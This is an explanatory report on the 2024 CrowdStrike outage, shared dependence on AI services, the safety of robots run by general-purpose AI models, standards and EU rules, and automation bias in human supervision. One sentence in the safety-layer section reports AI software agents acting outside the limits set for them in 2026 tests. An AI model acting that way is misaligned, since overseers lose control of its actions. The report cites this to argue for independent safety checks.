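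Krebs on Security (2024) reported that someone had to start each machine in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, then delete the file and restart. At Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, 45,000 computers crashed, according to Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*. If each repair took ten minutes, including the walk to the next machine, 200 technicians would have needed almost five eight-hour shifts to fix them all. By July 29, CrowdStrike had about 99% of its Windows sensors back online across all its customers, and the remaining gap was within the normal weekly variation.

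### Disrupted services at hospitals

In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) estimated how many American hospitals had problems. They were already scanning hospitals' internet connections to detect ransomware attacks, so they could compare July 19 with the two weeks before it.

Every three hours, the researchers' software contacted the internet addresses of hospitals that use Epic, a common patient records system, and counted how many responded. The researchers recorded a disruption when a hospital's count differed from its usual level by at least two standard deviations, a measure of how much the count normally varies. A second scan tested the connections that records systems use to exchange data with other software.

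The researchers found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%). Of the 1,098 services affected, they classified 239 as directly involved in patient care, such as fetal monitoring and systems for viewing medical images. About 58% of the disruptions found by the first scan ended within six hours, but 43 lasted more than two days. The paper calls these 43 "services", though its percentages only make sense if they are hospitals.

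CrowdStrike called the study "junk science" in a statement to Becker's Hospital Review, reported in *CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals*. It said the researchers had not checked whether the affected systems ran Windows or had Falcon installed, had not asked the hospitals, and had ignored an outage of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, at about the same time.

These are fair criticisms. Microsoft confirmed that the Azure problems were unrelated to CrowdStrike, so some hospitals may have had trouble because of Azure alone. Chance could account for others. If the normal counts followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of hospitals, or around 50 of the 2,232, would fall below the researchers' threshold in any single scan.

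But calling the study "junk science" goes too far. The second scan found an average of six failed connections a day before the outage, 128 on July 19 and about ten a day afterwards. CrowdStrike's update is the obvious main cause of that spike. The method could also miss affected hospitals, because a hospital whose bedside computers had all crashed would look normal from outside if its public servers still responded. The figure of 759 is therefore a rough estimate that could be too high or too low. The study didn't measure whether any patients came to harm.

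### Factories, ports and air freight

The evidence on factories is thinner. Tesla halted some production lines in Texas and Nevada, according to unnamed sources cited in *Tesla halted some production lines due to global IT outage* (Jin and Sriram, 2024). Their account is more credible because an internal email that Reuters saw listed "manufacturing devices" among the crashed machines. NDTV reported that some night-shift workers went home early, and that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the outage had given "a seizure to the automotive supply chain".

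Ports recovered quickly. Port Houston closed two container terminals but reopened them at around 9 a.m., according to FreightWaves. One Los Angeles terminal cancelled part of a shift, Automotive Logistics reported. FreightWaves listed the port of New York and New Jersey as unaffected, but SupplyChainBrain's *Could Take Days or Even Weeks for Air Freight to Recover* reported that a terminal there was down for some hours. Union Pacific was the only major American freight railway to report problems that morning, according to The Nightly's *Global freight systems likely to be in chaotic state for weeks*.

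Air travel and air freight had more trouble. FreightWaves reported about 27,000 delayed flights and nearly 2,800 cancellations on the Friday. A port with spare capacity can clear a backlog of containers overnight, but air freight was already short of space because companies were avoiding the Red Sea shipping route. A full cargo plane has no room for the previous day's parcels, so even one lost day caused further delays.

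The outage's effect on an airline depended heavily on its choice of supplier. By Friday afternoon, United had cancelled 12% of its schedule and American 7.5%, while Southwest and Alaska did not use the CrowdStrike software, according to OPB (2024). Southwest and Alaska depended on other suppliers that could also have failed, so they weren't necessarily better prepared.

### The arithmetic of shared dependence

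Suppose 1,000 sites each fail on one day in 1,000. If their faults are separate, about one site is down on a typical day, and the others can help it. If all the sites depend on one piece of software and fail only when it does, they all go down together on one day in 1,000:

| | Separate faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of sites down per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days a year with no site down | 134 | 364 or 365 |
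| More than ten sites down at once | Once in about 285,000 years | Once in about 2.7 years |

A manager who looks only at average reliability would see no difference between the two arrangements. The shared one would even seem better most of the time, because nothing would go wrong for years.

The averages match only if every site is working again the next day, which is unlikely after a shared fault. Suppose technicians can repair ten sites a day. With separate faults, they would almost never fall behind, and the sites would lose about 1,000 working days in total over 1,000 days. After a shared fault, the last of the 1,000 sites would wait 100 days, and the total loss would be 50,500 working days. Common-cause failures therefore tend to increase the average damage as well as concentrate it.

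A hospital whose computers fail can divert ambulances to its neighbours, but that doesn't work if the neighbours use the same software. In the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *How CrowdStrike update crashed computers around the world*, Gregory Falco, an engineer at Cornell University, blamed the outage on reliance on "very few companies". Using several suppliers would limit the damage from any one of them, but it costs more and gives an organisation more software to maintain.

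### Remedies and what they cost

CrowdStrike now releases its content files in stages too. Each file goes first to a small test group, and the company checks for crashes before sending it to more computers. Channel Dive reports that Microsoft said it would require other security companies to release updates gradually.

Suppose a file goes to 0.1% of computers, then to 1%, 10% and finally all of them, with a four-hour wait between steps. The July file would have crashed about 8,500 computers instead of 8.5 million, as long as someone noticed within four hours. But a good file would reach most customers 12 hours later than before. If it blocks an attack that is already under way, some of them will be attacked during those 12 hours.

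Delaying security updates is becoming riskier because AI tools are finding more flaws, and companies are rushing to fix them before hackers can use them. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that this rush can itself cause glitches. A company could send emergency updates to everyone at once, but those are the updates it would have the least time to test. Even in an emergency, it seems worth sending the update to a small group first, because an hour's delay would have been enough to reveal a fault as obvious as CrowdStrike's.

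CrowdStrike also gave customers more control over when and where they install content files. This helps large organisations that can test an update on a few machines first. Mass General Brigham now tests changes more strictly and plans exactly when to make them. A small clinic can't test updates several times a day, so it still depends on the supplier's testing.

Rollback, which means returning to the last version that worked, failed in 2024 because the crashed computers couldn't receive the older file. A better system keeps a working version on the machine and returns to it automatically after repeated crashes. CrowdStrike has since added part of this to Falcon, which can now detect a series of crashes and start the computer in safe mode.

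Microsoft is working to let security software run outside the kernel, where a crash would do less damage. In June 2025, it announced a private preview for some security companies (*The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025), but Channel Dive reports that customers may not see the results for years. Security software outside the kernel would be slower and easier for malware to attack, and it might detect a malicious program only after the program had started. Some products will probably keep a small part in the kernel.

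Hospitals need a way to work without computers, but many of their staff have never done it. Paul Biddinger, who oversees emergency preparedness at Mass General Brigham, guessed that perhaps half the workforce had never really worked on paper. The old paper forms had a blank space for a drug order, while the new ones have boxes for the dose, concentration and time. Each clinical area also has a computer that stores essential records in case the network fails. These measures are sensible and fairly cheap, but staff have to practise using them, which takes time away from patients.

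### When many sites share one AI model

A shared AI model can fail by becoming unavailable or by giving bad output. Outages are already common. On February 12, 2026, a routine update caused the servers handling most ChatGPT traffic to reject requests, and successful requests fell by about 35% at the worst point, according to OpenAI. The service recovered within 20 minutes. OpenAI could fix the problem on its own servers, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had to repair their machines one by one.

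A second route to the same model can help. During an outage of Anthropic's Claude models in June 2026, customers who reached them through Google's or Amazon's cloud services were not affected, TechRound reports. A backup model from a different company can still fail at the same time as the main one. On September 3, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had outages that overlapped for more than an hour, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. If each service were down 1% of the time and the outages were independent, all three would be down together for only about 30 seconds a year. The overlap could have been bad luck, or it could have had a shared cause, such as users of one service moving to another and overloading it.

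OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) lists no physical harm from the September outages. The clearest recent example of a shared system stopping physical operations was a communications failure that grounded flights across the United States for several hours on November 13, 2026. It didn't involve an AI service. Hanna and Muldowney report in *Why is Everything Breaking?* that officials eventually blamed newly installed fibre-optic cable. Microsoft's email and office software failed at about the same time, but Walker (2026) reports in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that the outages were probably unconnected.

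As companies connect more machines to shared models, an outage could stop physical work too. A robot that gets its instructions over the internet should be able to reach a safe state without the connection. A warehouse robot might only need to stop, but a hospital robot carrying urgent blood samples should also alert someone who can collect them.

Bad output is harder to deal with than a crash, which is obvious within minutes, because the service would still appear to be working. A new version of a model might handle most tasks better than the old one but occasionally move a robot arm towards someone's head. Companies can also change a model's behaviour through new parameters or rewritten instructions, without changing the surrounding program. They should test and stage those changes as carefully as changes to code, since the CrowdStrike update that caused the outage was "configuration data".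 Changes to medical AI that the FDA has approved in advance still need to be released gradually.

A staged release would also need to last much longer. Suppose a new version causes a dangerous movement once in every 1,000 days of robot operation. A one-day trial on ten robots would have only a 1% chance of revealing the problem, but a release to 1,000 robots would cause about one dangerous movement a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing the problem in a trial, the company would have to run 100 robots for about 30 days, preferably behind fences.

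Few companies will want to wait a month for every update. They could instead run the new version alongside the old one, with only the old one controlling the robot, and look for cases where their outputs differ. This needs more computing power and can't show how people would react to the new movements, but a company could collect thousands of robot-days of evidence before the new version controls any robots.

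## Robots run by general-purpose AI models

A robot run by general-purpose AI usually has three layers, and a bad update to any of them could cause harm. A language model plans the task, a vision-language-action model turns each step into movements, and a conventional controller drives the motors. Some companies merge the two AI models into one. In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a slightly different division that includes the cloud services a developer uses to update a whole fleet. They observe that a fault usually spreads beyond the layer where it began.

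### Following one instruction

Suppose a nurse tells a hospital robot, "Get the tablets for bed 4 from the trolley and hand them to me." The planner breaks this into steps: drive to the trolley, find the right tray, pick it up, drive back and hold it out. For each step, the vision-language-action model receives camera images and a short instruction such as "pick up the tray", and outputs the next positions for the arm and hand. The controller compares these with the current positions of the joints and adjusts the power to each motor.

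| Layer | Possible error | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Confuses bed 4 with bed 14, or leaves out the step of checking the label | A barcode check against the patient's prescription |
| Vision-language-action model | Glare hides the edge of a tray, and the hand closes on the next one or swings towards the nurse | Another barcode scan after the pick-up, and a separate sensor that stops the arm near people |
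| Controller | A programming mistake doubles the speed | A fixed limit on motor speed |
| Cloud service | An update changes how the robot grips trays | A trial on a few robots before the rest get the update |

The layers work at very different speeds. In Helix, a system that the robot maker Figure introduced in February 2025, the planning part ran seven to nine times a second and the part that produced movements ran 200 times a second. An arm moving at one metre per second would travel about 12 cm between outputs of the planning part, but only 5 mm between outputs of the faster part. The lower layers therefore have to prevent last-moment collisions.

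The lowest layer of robot control software is changing too. In January 2026, Figure replaced more than 100,000 lines of hand-written control code with a neural network that keeps the robot balanced as it moves. The network is harder for engineers to inspect than the code it replaced.

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) warns that a robot can appear to do every step well while small errors build up. It might pick the wrong tray at the start, carry it perfectly and cause harm only at the end. Long tasks also give it more chances to fail. If a robot has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and errors are independent, it completes a ten-step task about 90% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task only about 60% of the time.

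Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but Feng and colleagues point out that checking the words doesn't establish whether a movement is physically safe. A request to heat some soup contains nothing harmful, but a robot could start a fire by microwaving the soup in a metal bowl, a danger that He, Fan and colleagues (2025) mention in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*.

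### Where the robots work, and with how much help

The best-documented factory trial took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month deployment in which the company's humanoid robot ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into a fixture, where other robots welded them.

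Those hours amount to about 125 ten-hour shifts, or 25 working weeks for one robot. Fortune reported in April 2025 that only one robot was doing the work at a time, which would fit these numbers, but Figure disputed the article. The robot loaded about 72 parts an hour. Figure aimed for no human interventions during a shift, but the actual number doesn't appear to be public.

BMW has since moved on to the next model, Figure 03, which is meant to sort parts into the order the assembly line needs, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*. eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026) reported that BMW is also expanding its humanoid tests in Leipzig. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reported that people were still faster than the humanoids in car factories that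 summer.

Agility Robotics announced in November 2025 that its two-legged robot, Digit, had moved more than 100,000 plastic crates at a GXO warehouse in Georgia. Digit did one repetitive job there, in an area separated from people. Amazon uses a single large model on 500 robots, which is probably a better example of general-purpose AI, but it doesn't publish a separate injury rate for those robots.

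Hospitals have less experience with this kind of robot. In 2025, Taichung Veterans General Hospital in Taiwan began testing Nurabot, a wheeled robot from Foxconn that carries supplies and uses a language model to talk to people. Foxconn estimated that it could reduce nurses' workload by up to 30%, but a robot could save nurses time and still need frequent rescues.

China is planning for much wider use. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the government aims to have the capacity to deploy 10,000 humanoids by the end of 2026. The target doesn't cover how many robots will actually be at work or how much human help each may need.

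Companies should publish how many hours their robots worked, how often a person stepped in, and why each time, because a count of completed tasks can hide a lot of human help. Figure's test in 30 homes is more informative than most because, as Salvador notes, a trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task. If a typical task had ten equally difficult steps, the 56% success rate would mean that the robot got each step right about 94% of the time.

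### Injuries, near misses and the Figure lawsuit

Nobody seems to publish a count of injuries involving robots run by general-purpose AI, and no death caused by one appears to have been publicly reported. This is only weak evidence that these robots are safe. Even if the robot at BMW hurt nobody in 1,250 hours, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it would injure someone less than once every 417 hours or so, on average.

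The most detailed public allegations come from Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, who sued the company in federal court in California in November 2025. He alleges that Figure fired him that September, days after his most direct safety complaints. According to his complaint, he warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that one had malfunctioned and cut a gash about 6 mm deep in a steel refrigerator door. He also alleges that the company weakened a safety plan after showing it to investors.

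Figure said it dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were false. Outsiders may find it hard to judge the firing, but an independent laboratory could measure how hard the robot hits. If the refrigerator story is true, it was a serious warning that outsiders learned about only because an employee went to court.

Videos are the other main source. In one from May 2025, a Unitree H1 humanoid hanging from a small crane suddenly thrashes its arms and legs while two men stand nearby. When another H1 behaved similarly that July, its owner explained that the robot had been running a whole-body balance program while its feet were off the ground. The program apparently kept correcting for a fall that wasn't happening. A control program in a situation it couldn't handle was enough to cause this accident, without a language model.

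Accidents may become more common as the robots leave their enclosures. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects this within 18 months, before the safety standards are ready. He quotes Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who thinks humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in collecting and learning from failures. iMerit has an interest in saying so, but a polished demonstration doesn't show how a robot copes with a child running past.

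### Experiments on the models

Researchers have started to measure how safe these models are, mostly in tests that don't put people near a moving robot. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the kind of judgement a planner needs. They used pictures of real scenes and hospital injury reports to generate undesirable situations, then compared the models' answers with people's judgements. The best combination was a model with a set of automatically generated written rules, which agreed with people 84.3% of the time.

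It therefore disagreed in about one case in six. Models have improved greatly since early 2025, so a current one would probably do better. But a planner that recognises a hazard in a picture may still fail to pass that information to the model that moves the arm.

In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), Fei, Wang and colleagues tested vision-language-action models on simulated tasks such as picking up and placing objects. They varied the camera angle, lighting, arm's starting position, wording of the instruction and other details. Modest changes to some of these, especially the camera angle and starting position, reduced success rates from 95% to below 30%.

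Changing the wording of the instruction made little difference because, as further tests showed, the models tended to ignore the instruction altogether. A failed task is often harmless, since an arm that misses a cup may touch nothing, but ignoring instructions is more worrying because the robot could also ignore a correction. In a factory, someone can also easily knock a camera out of position.

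Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tried a remedy in *SafeVLA* (2025). Developers often train robot models by rewarding them for completing tasks. These researchers also assigned a cost to unsafe events in a simulated home, such as disturbing fragile objects, and in simplified form trained the model to maximise:

**reward − λ × (cost − permitted cost)**

The weight λ rises while the cost is above the permitted level, so training emphasizes safety more and more until the model meets the limit. The total cost of unsafe events was about 84% lower than with the leading earlier method, and the success rate was slightly higher. However, a limit on average cost still allows an occasional serious accident.

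Kim and colleagues found limited evidence for safety measures at the stage where a model generates movements, which is where SafeVLA works. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, with less attention to cybersecurity and standards.

### What 885 software bugs reveal

Ordinary programming mistakes can be just as dangerous as a bad AI model. *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) examined 80 robot software projects, nine of them commercial. The study started with 6,813 reports and requests and 17,127 records of code changes. Removing duplicates, feature requests and problems without good enough evidence left 885 bugs. Six researchers working in pairs classified their causes and symptoms.

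The bugs produced 840 recorded symptoms, of which 42 were conflicts or collisions, in simulation or the real world. Another 89 were unexpected movements, such as a jittering arm. The paper reports 316 symptoms specific to AI-run robots, but the categories in its table add up to 348.

Surprisingly few of the bad movements had a cause specific to AI:

| Symptom | Total | AI-specific cause | Ordinary programming cause |
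|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts and collisions | 42 | 7 | 35 |
| Unexpected movements | 89 | 2 | 87 |

Therefore, 93% of these 131 symptoms had ordinary causes, such as storing the wrong value or misusing functions from other software. Better AI models would not have prevented most of these symptoms.

The true share of AI errors could be higher. Developers can report and repair a wrong value in a program, but when a model occasionally makes a bad movement, there may be no line of code to fix. The study also excluded closed-source robots such as Tesla's Optimus. Still, its figures are a good reason to test the ordinary software around the model as carefully as the model itself.

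### Why older safety proofs don't fit

Functional safety normally starts from a list of tasks and hazards, but nobody can write such a list for a robot that accepts spoken instructions in a busy ward. If 20 features of a scene matter, such as the lighting and the position of each person, and each can take ten values, there are 10²⁰ combinations. A computer checking a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all.

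He and colleagues therefore recommend proving a limit on the overall risk instead of trying to prove that every situation is safe. They give each situation a score of 1 if the robot behaves unsafely and 0 if it doesn't, then average the scores according to how often each situation occurs. The aim is to prove that:

**average score < maximum acceptable risk**

The goal is sensible, but the result depends on knowing how often each situation occurs, so a limit calculated from quiet warehouses may not hold in a crowded one. He and colleagues also warn that simulated tests can underestimate the risk.

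Real-world testing takes a long time if dangerous failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a robot has less than one dangerous failure per million hours, a company would need to run it for about three million hours without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 1,000 robots working ten hours a day would take 300 days. If the company changed the model every 30 days, each version would run for only 300,000 hours, which without a dangerous failure would show a rate below one per 100,000 hours. Evidence from earlier versions would help only if the company could show that the changes didn't affect safety.

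Cutting the power could also make a humanoid fall. If a 1.7-metre-tall robot toppled like a uniform rod, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second, 28 times the usual speed limit for a robot arm when a technician works beside it. It might be better for the robot to crouch or sit before switching off, but this takes time and needs working motors.

Even a robot that can't fall may cause trouble by stopping halfway through a task. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) recommends deciding in advance how a robot should finish or abandon each action when it loses permission to continue. Testers should then withdraw permission at random moments and compare what the robot does with the plan. This would be a good test for a hospital robot, which might be holding a glass bottle or blocking a doorway when permission is withdrawn.

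### A safety layer outside the model

The main solution to these problems is a simple safety layer, separate from the AI, that limits the robot's speed, force and working area regardless of the model's output. Feng and colleagues support such checks during operation, along with hardware safeguards. The repaired Therac-25 had a similar protection, an independent circuit that cut off excessive beams.

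One common method is a control barrier function, a formula that keeps a system from crossing a safety boundary. For a robot approaching a person who is standing still, a simple version is:

**maximum approach speed = k × (distance − minimum distance)**

If k is 1 per second and the minimum distance is half a metre, the limits are:

| Distance to the person | Maximum approach speed |
|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m/s |
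| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 |

If the model outputs a speed of 1.2 metres per second when the robot is one metre from a person, the safety layer reduces it to 0.5. A real system must also allow for the person's movement, sensor delays and braking. But engineers can test these few quantities much more thoroughly than a model with billions of parameters.

The safety layer needs its own sensors and processor. If it uses the same camera as the model, one dirty lens could blind both. In some 2026 tests, AI software agents acted outside the limits set for them, which machines with fixed programs do not do. Neither the model nor updates to it should therefore be able to change the safety layer's settings.

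The safety layer limits a robot's speed, force and area of movement, but it can't prevent harm caused by movements within those limits. A robot could hand a nurse the wrong tablets or put a metal bowl in a microwave without exceeding any of them. Gill-Lakhowal makes the related point that a physically safe action may still be one the robot has no permission to perform.

Hospitals need a different safeguard for medicines. The trolley could unlock only the drawer for the patient whose wristband the nurse has scanned, so that if the planner chose the wrong drawer, the robot couldn't open it. This kind of safeguard works well for a short list of dangerous tasks. It won't cover everything a general-purpose robot might do, which is a good reason for hospitals to limit its tasks.

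Tight limits can also make a robot too slow to be useful. A robot that stops whenever someone passes may spend most of the day standing still in a corridor, and managers will want to loosen the settings. The people who approve such a change should not be responsible for the robot's productivity.

### Standards for robots that move around

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, doesn't cover the risks of a robot that travels. In the United States, the R15.08 series fills much of this gap. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers its installation and use in fleets. A3 (2026) published Part 3, ANSI/A3 R15.08-3-2026, on April 23, 2026. It covers the duties of companies that use the robots.

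Part 3 emphasises risk assessment and managing changes to the robots and their workplace. This suits AI-run robots because a new model version or a rearranged warehouse can make an old risk assessment wrong. But a user can reassess an update only if the supplier announces it and explains what has changed.

Robots that have to balance still lack a finished international standard. According to the proposal for one, published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, and the standard for service robots doesn't apply in industrial settings. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was a working draft in June 2025, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/WD 25785-1*. By June 2026, it was a committee draft under review by the committee, according to ISO. It normally has to pass further rounds of comment and voting before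 publication.

The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It leaves out medical robots and robots in homes, so a humanoid on a hospital ward would probably not be covered even after the draft is published. It also covers only the robot itself, leaving installation for particular jobs to a separate Part 2. With fixed robots, many of the worst hazards come from the installation.

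China's draft plan calls for at least 100 standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including ability tests, safety rules and a unique identifier for each robot, Xinhua reports. The identifiers could be especially useful because investigators could use them to link an accident to a particular robot and its history. Setting limits that a laboratory can test matters more than the number of standards.

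### The EU Machinery Regulation

New machinery rules take effect in the European Union on January 20, 2027, replacing a 2006 directive, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. Unlike R15.08, these rules are law. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that can operate with some autonomy. Their control systems must keep them within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Manufacturers must make it possible to record the safety decisions of software-based safety systems and keep each record for a year.

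The requirement for a defined task is hard to apply to a robot sold to do almost anything. A manufacturer could define the task as broadly as "handling household objects", but then the requirement would prevent very little. A list of forbidden objects and places would be more useful, and inspectors could test it.

The regulation also requires a machine's power to be cut after a normal stop, but allows it to stay on when operation requires it, as long as the machine monitors and maintains the stop. Designers of walking robots will probably rely on this exception. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, which seems to rule out letting a humanoid fall on someone.

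The rules are strictest when machine learning performs a safety function, such as detecting people and stopping the robot. If that function is self-evolving, an outside body must assess it, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. Manufacturers therefore have a good reason to use a conventional safety layer, even if AI controls everything else.

But the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the term could cover only systems that keep learning after they go into use, or also those that finish learning beforehand. Most current AI models are in the second group. The narrow reading would leave out many of the robots people worry about, including those whose behaviour changes because the developer sends a new model every month.

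A 2026 amendment complicated the timetable. To avoid overlap with the machinery rules, it removed most of the direct requirements that the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, placed on high-risk AI in machinery. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements, including incident reporting, to the machinery rules by August 2, 2028, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

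Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers* calls the wait a "two-year limbo", which is partly fair. The general machinery requirements will apply from January 2027, and during the wait manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act. But for about 18 months, a company could sell a new AI-run robot under the machinery rules before the missing AI requirements take effect. If the robot's model stopped learning before the sale, the company might also argue that the rules on self-evolving machines don't apply.

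## Human supervision of automated systems

The EU's new machinery rules require that people be able to correct a self-evolving machine at all times. That helps only if someone notices the problem, understands it and still has time to act. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation makes all three harder. She wrote mainly about process plants and aircraft cockpits, but her argument applies to anyone whose job is to watch a machine.

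### Bainbridge's argument

Designers who regard people as unreliable automate as much as they can. The operator is left with whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over if it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. After years of only watching, an expert may perform like a novice again. Operators usually have to step in when something is already wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. An operator who is out of practice may not be able to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own corrections.

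Knowledge fades too, because people learn how a process behaves by controlling it. Bainbridge noted a concern that operators of automated plants at the time were relying on skills they had learned when they ran things by hand, which later generations would not have. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Some manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process, but someone responding to a sudden alarm can't do that.

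Staying attentive to an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge called it "impossible" for even a highly motivated person to do so for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She cited the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report any double jumps. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and roughly a quarter after that, so "impossible" seems too strong. But Mackworth's signals came every few minutes, while a dangerous fault might come once a year, so his results may understate how often people would miss one.

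Alarms can detect some faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The computer may also have been installed because it makes better decisions than the operator, who then can't check those decisions as they happen. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

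### Too much trust and too little

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named three ways people and automation can go wrong together. "Misuse" means relying on a machine too much, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a faulty navigation system for more than a day in 1995, until the ship ran aground. "Disuse" means relying on a machine too little, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. "Abuse" means that designers and managers automate a job without considering how well people can do the tasks that remain.

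The best experiments on misuse come from medicine. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans with advice that supposedly came from a new AI system. The advice was always right for the first ten scans, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the results:

| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
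|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect is probably smaller in a real clinic. Sánchez points out that the advice was wrong far more often than advice from real systems, and that no patient depended on the answers. The middle column also includes any help the radiologists got from correct advice, so the gap overstates how much worse they did than they would have alone.

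Another experiment, though small, did compare readers with their own unaided performance. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. With AI, they also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

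People who agree with a machine's wrong answer might have made the same mistake without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, published in September 2026, doctors who saw the AI's wrong diagnosis gave it as their own in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), while doctors who couldn't see it made the same mistake in 19 of 47 (40%). Many of the cases were probably misleading even without the AI, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

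People also defer to other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human expert. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (January 2026), second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion from an AI than one from a colleague.

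Ignoring an automated system when it is right can also cause errors. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus, which can lead to cancer, examiners disregarded correct AI advice and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. They changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one after correct advice in only about 8%.

### Trials in which AI helped

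The Swedish MASAI trial, the largest here, is much more encouraging than these experiments. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Two radiologists ordinarily read each scan. With AI support, the system sent each scan to one or two radiologists depending on its risk score and marked suspicious areas for them, according to Lund University.

Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in ordinary screening, and had 44% fewer readings to do. In the final results, reported in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screening rounds with AI, compared with 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that the lighter workload didn't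 lead to more missed cancers.

AI has helped less with open-ended diagnosis. In a trial with 50 physicians, those who could consult GPT-4, a now outdated model, had a median score of 76%, and those who couldn't had 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, better than the physicians who could consult it. Sánchez suggests that a marked spot on a scan is easy to check, whereas checking a well-worded diagnosis takes about as much thought as making one. The trial didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, it would also apply to a supervisor approving a robot's plan for a long task.

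### Did Polish doctors lose their skill?

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted. Four Polish centers introduced AI that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The centers used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

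The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The researchers told GI & Hepatology News that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior".

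However, a before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the AI researcher Venet Osmani noted that the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, which could have left doctors rushed or tired. This objection is weaker because Poland had suspended its screening program, which gave the centers room for other patients, so the doctors' total workload may not have risen as much. But the centers also took more people from the waiting list, who may have differed from the earlier patients.

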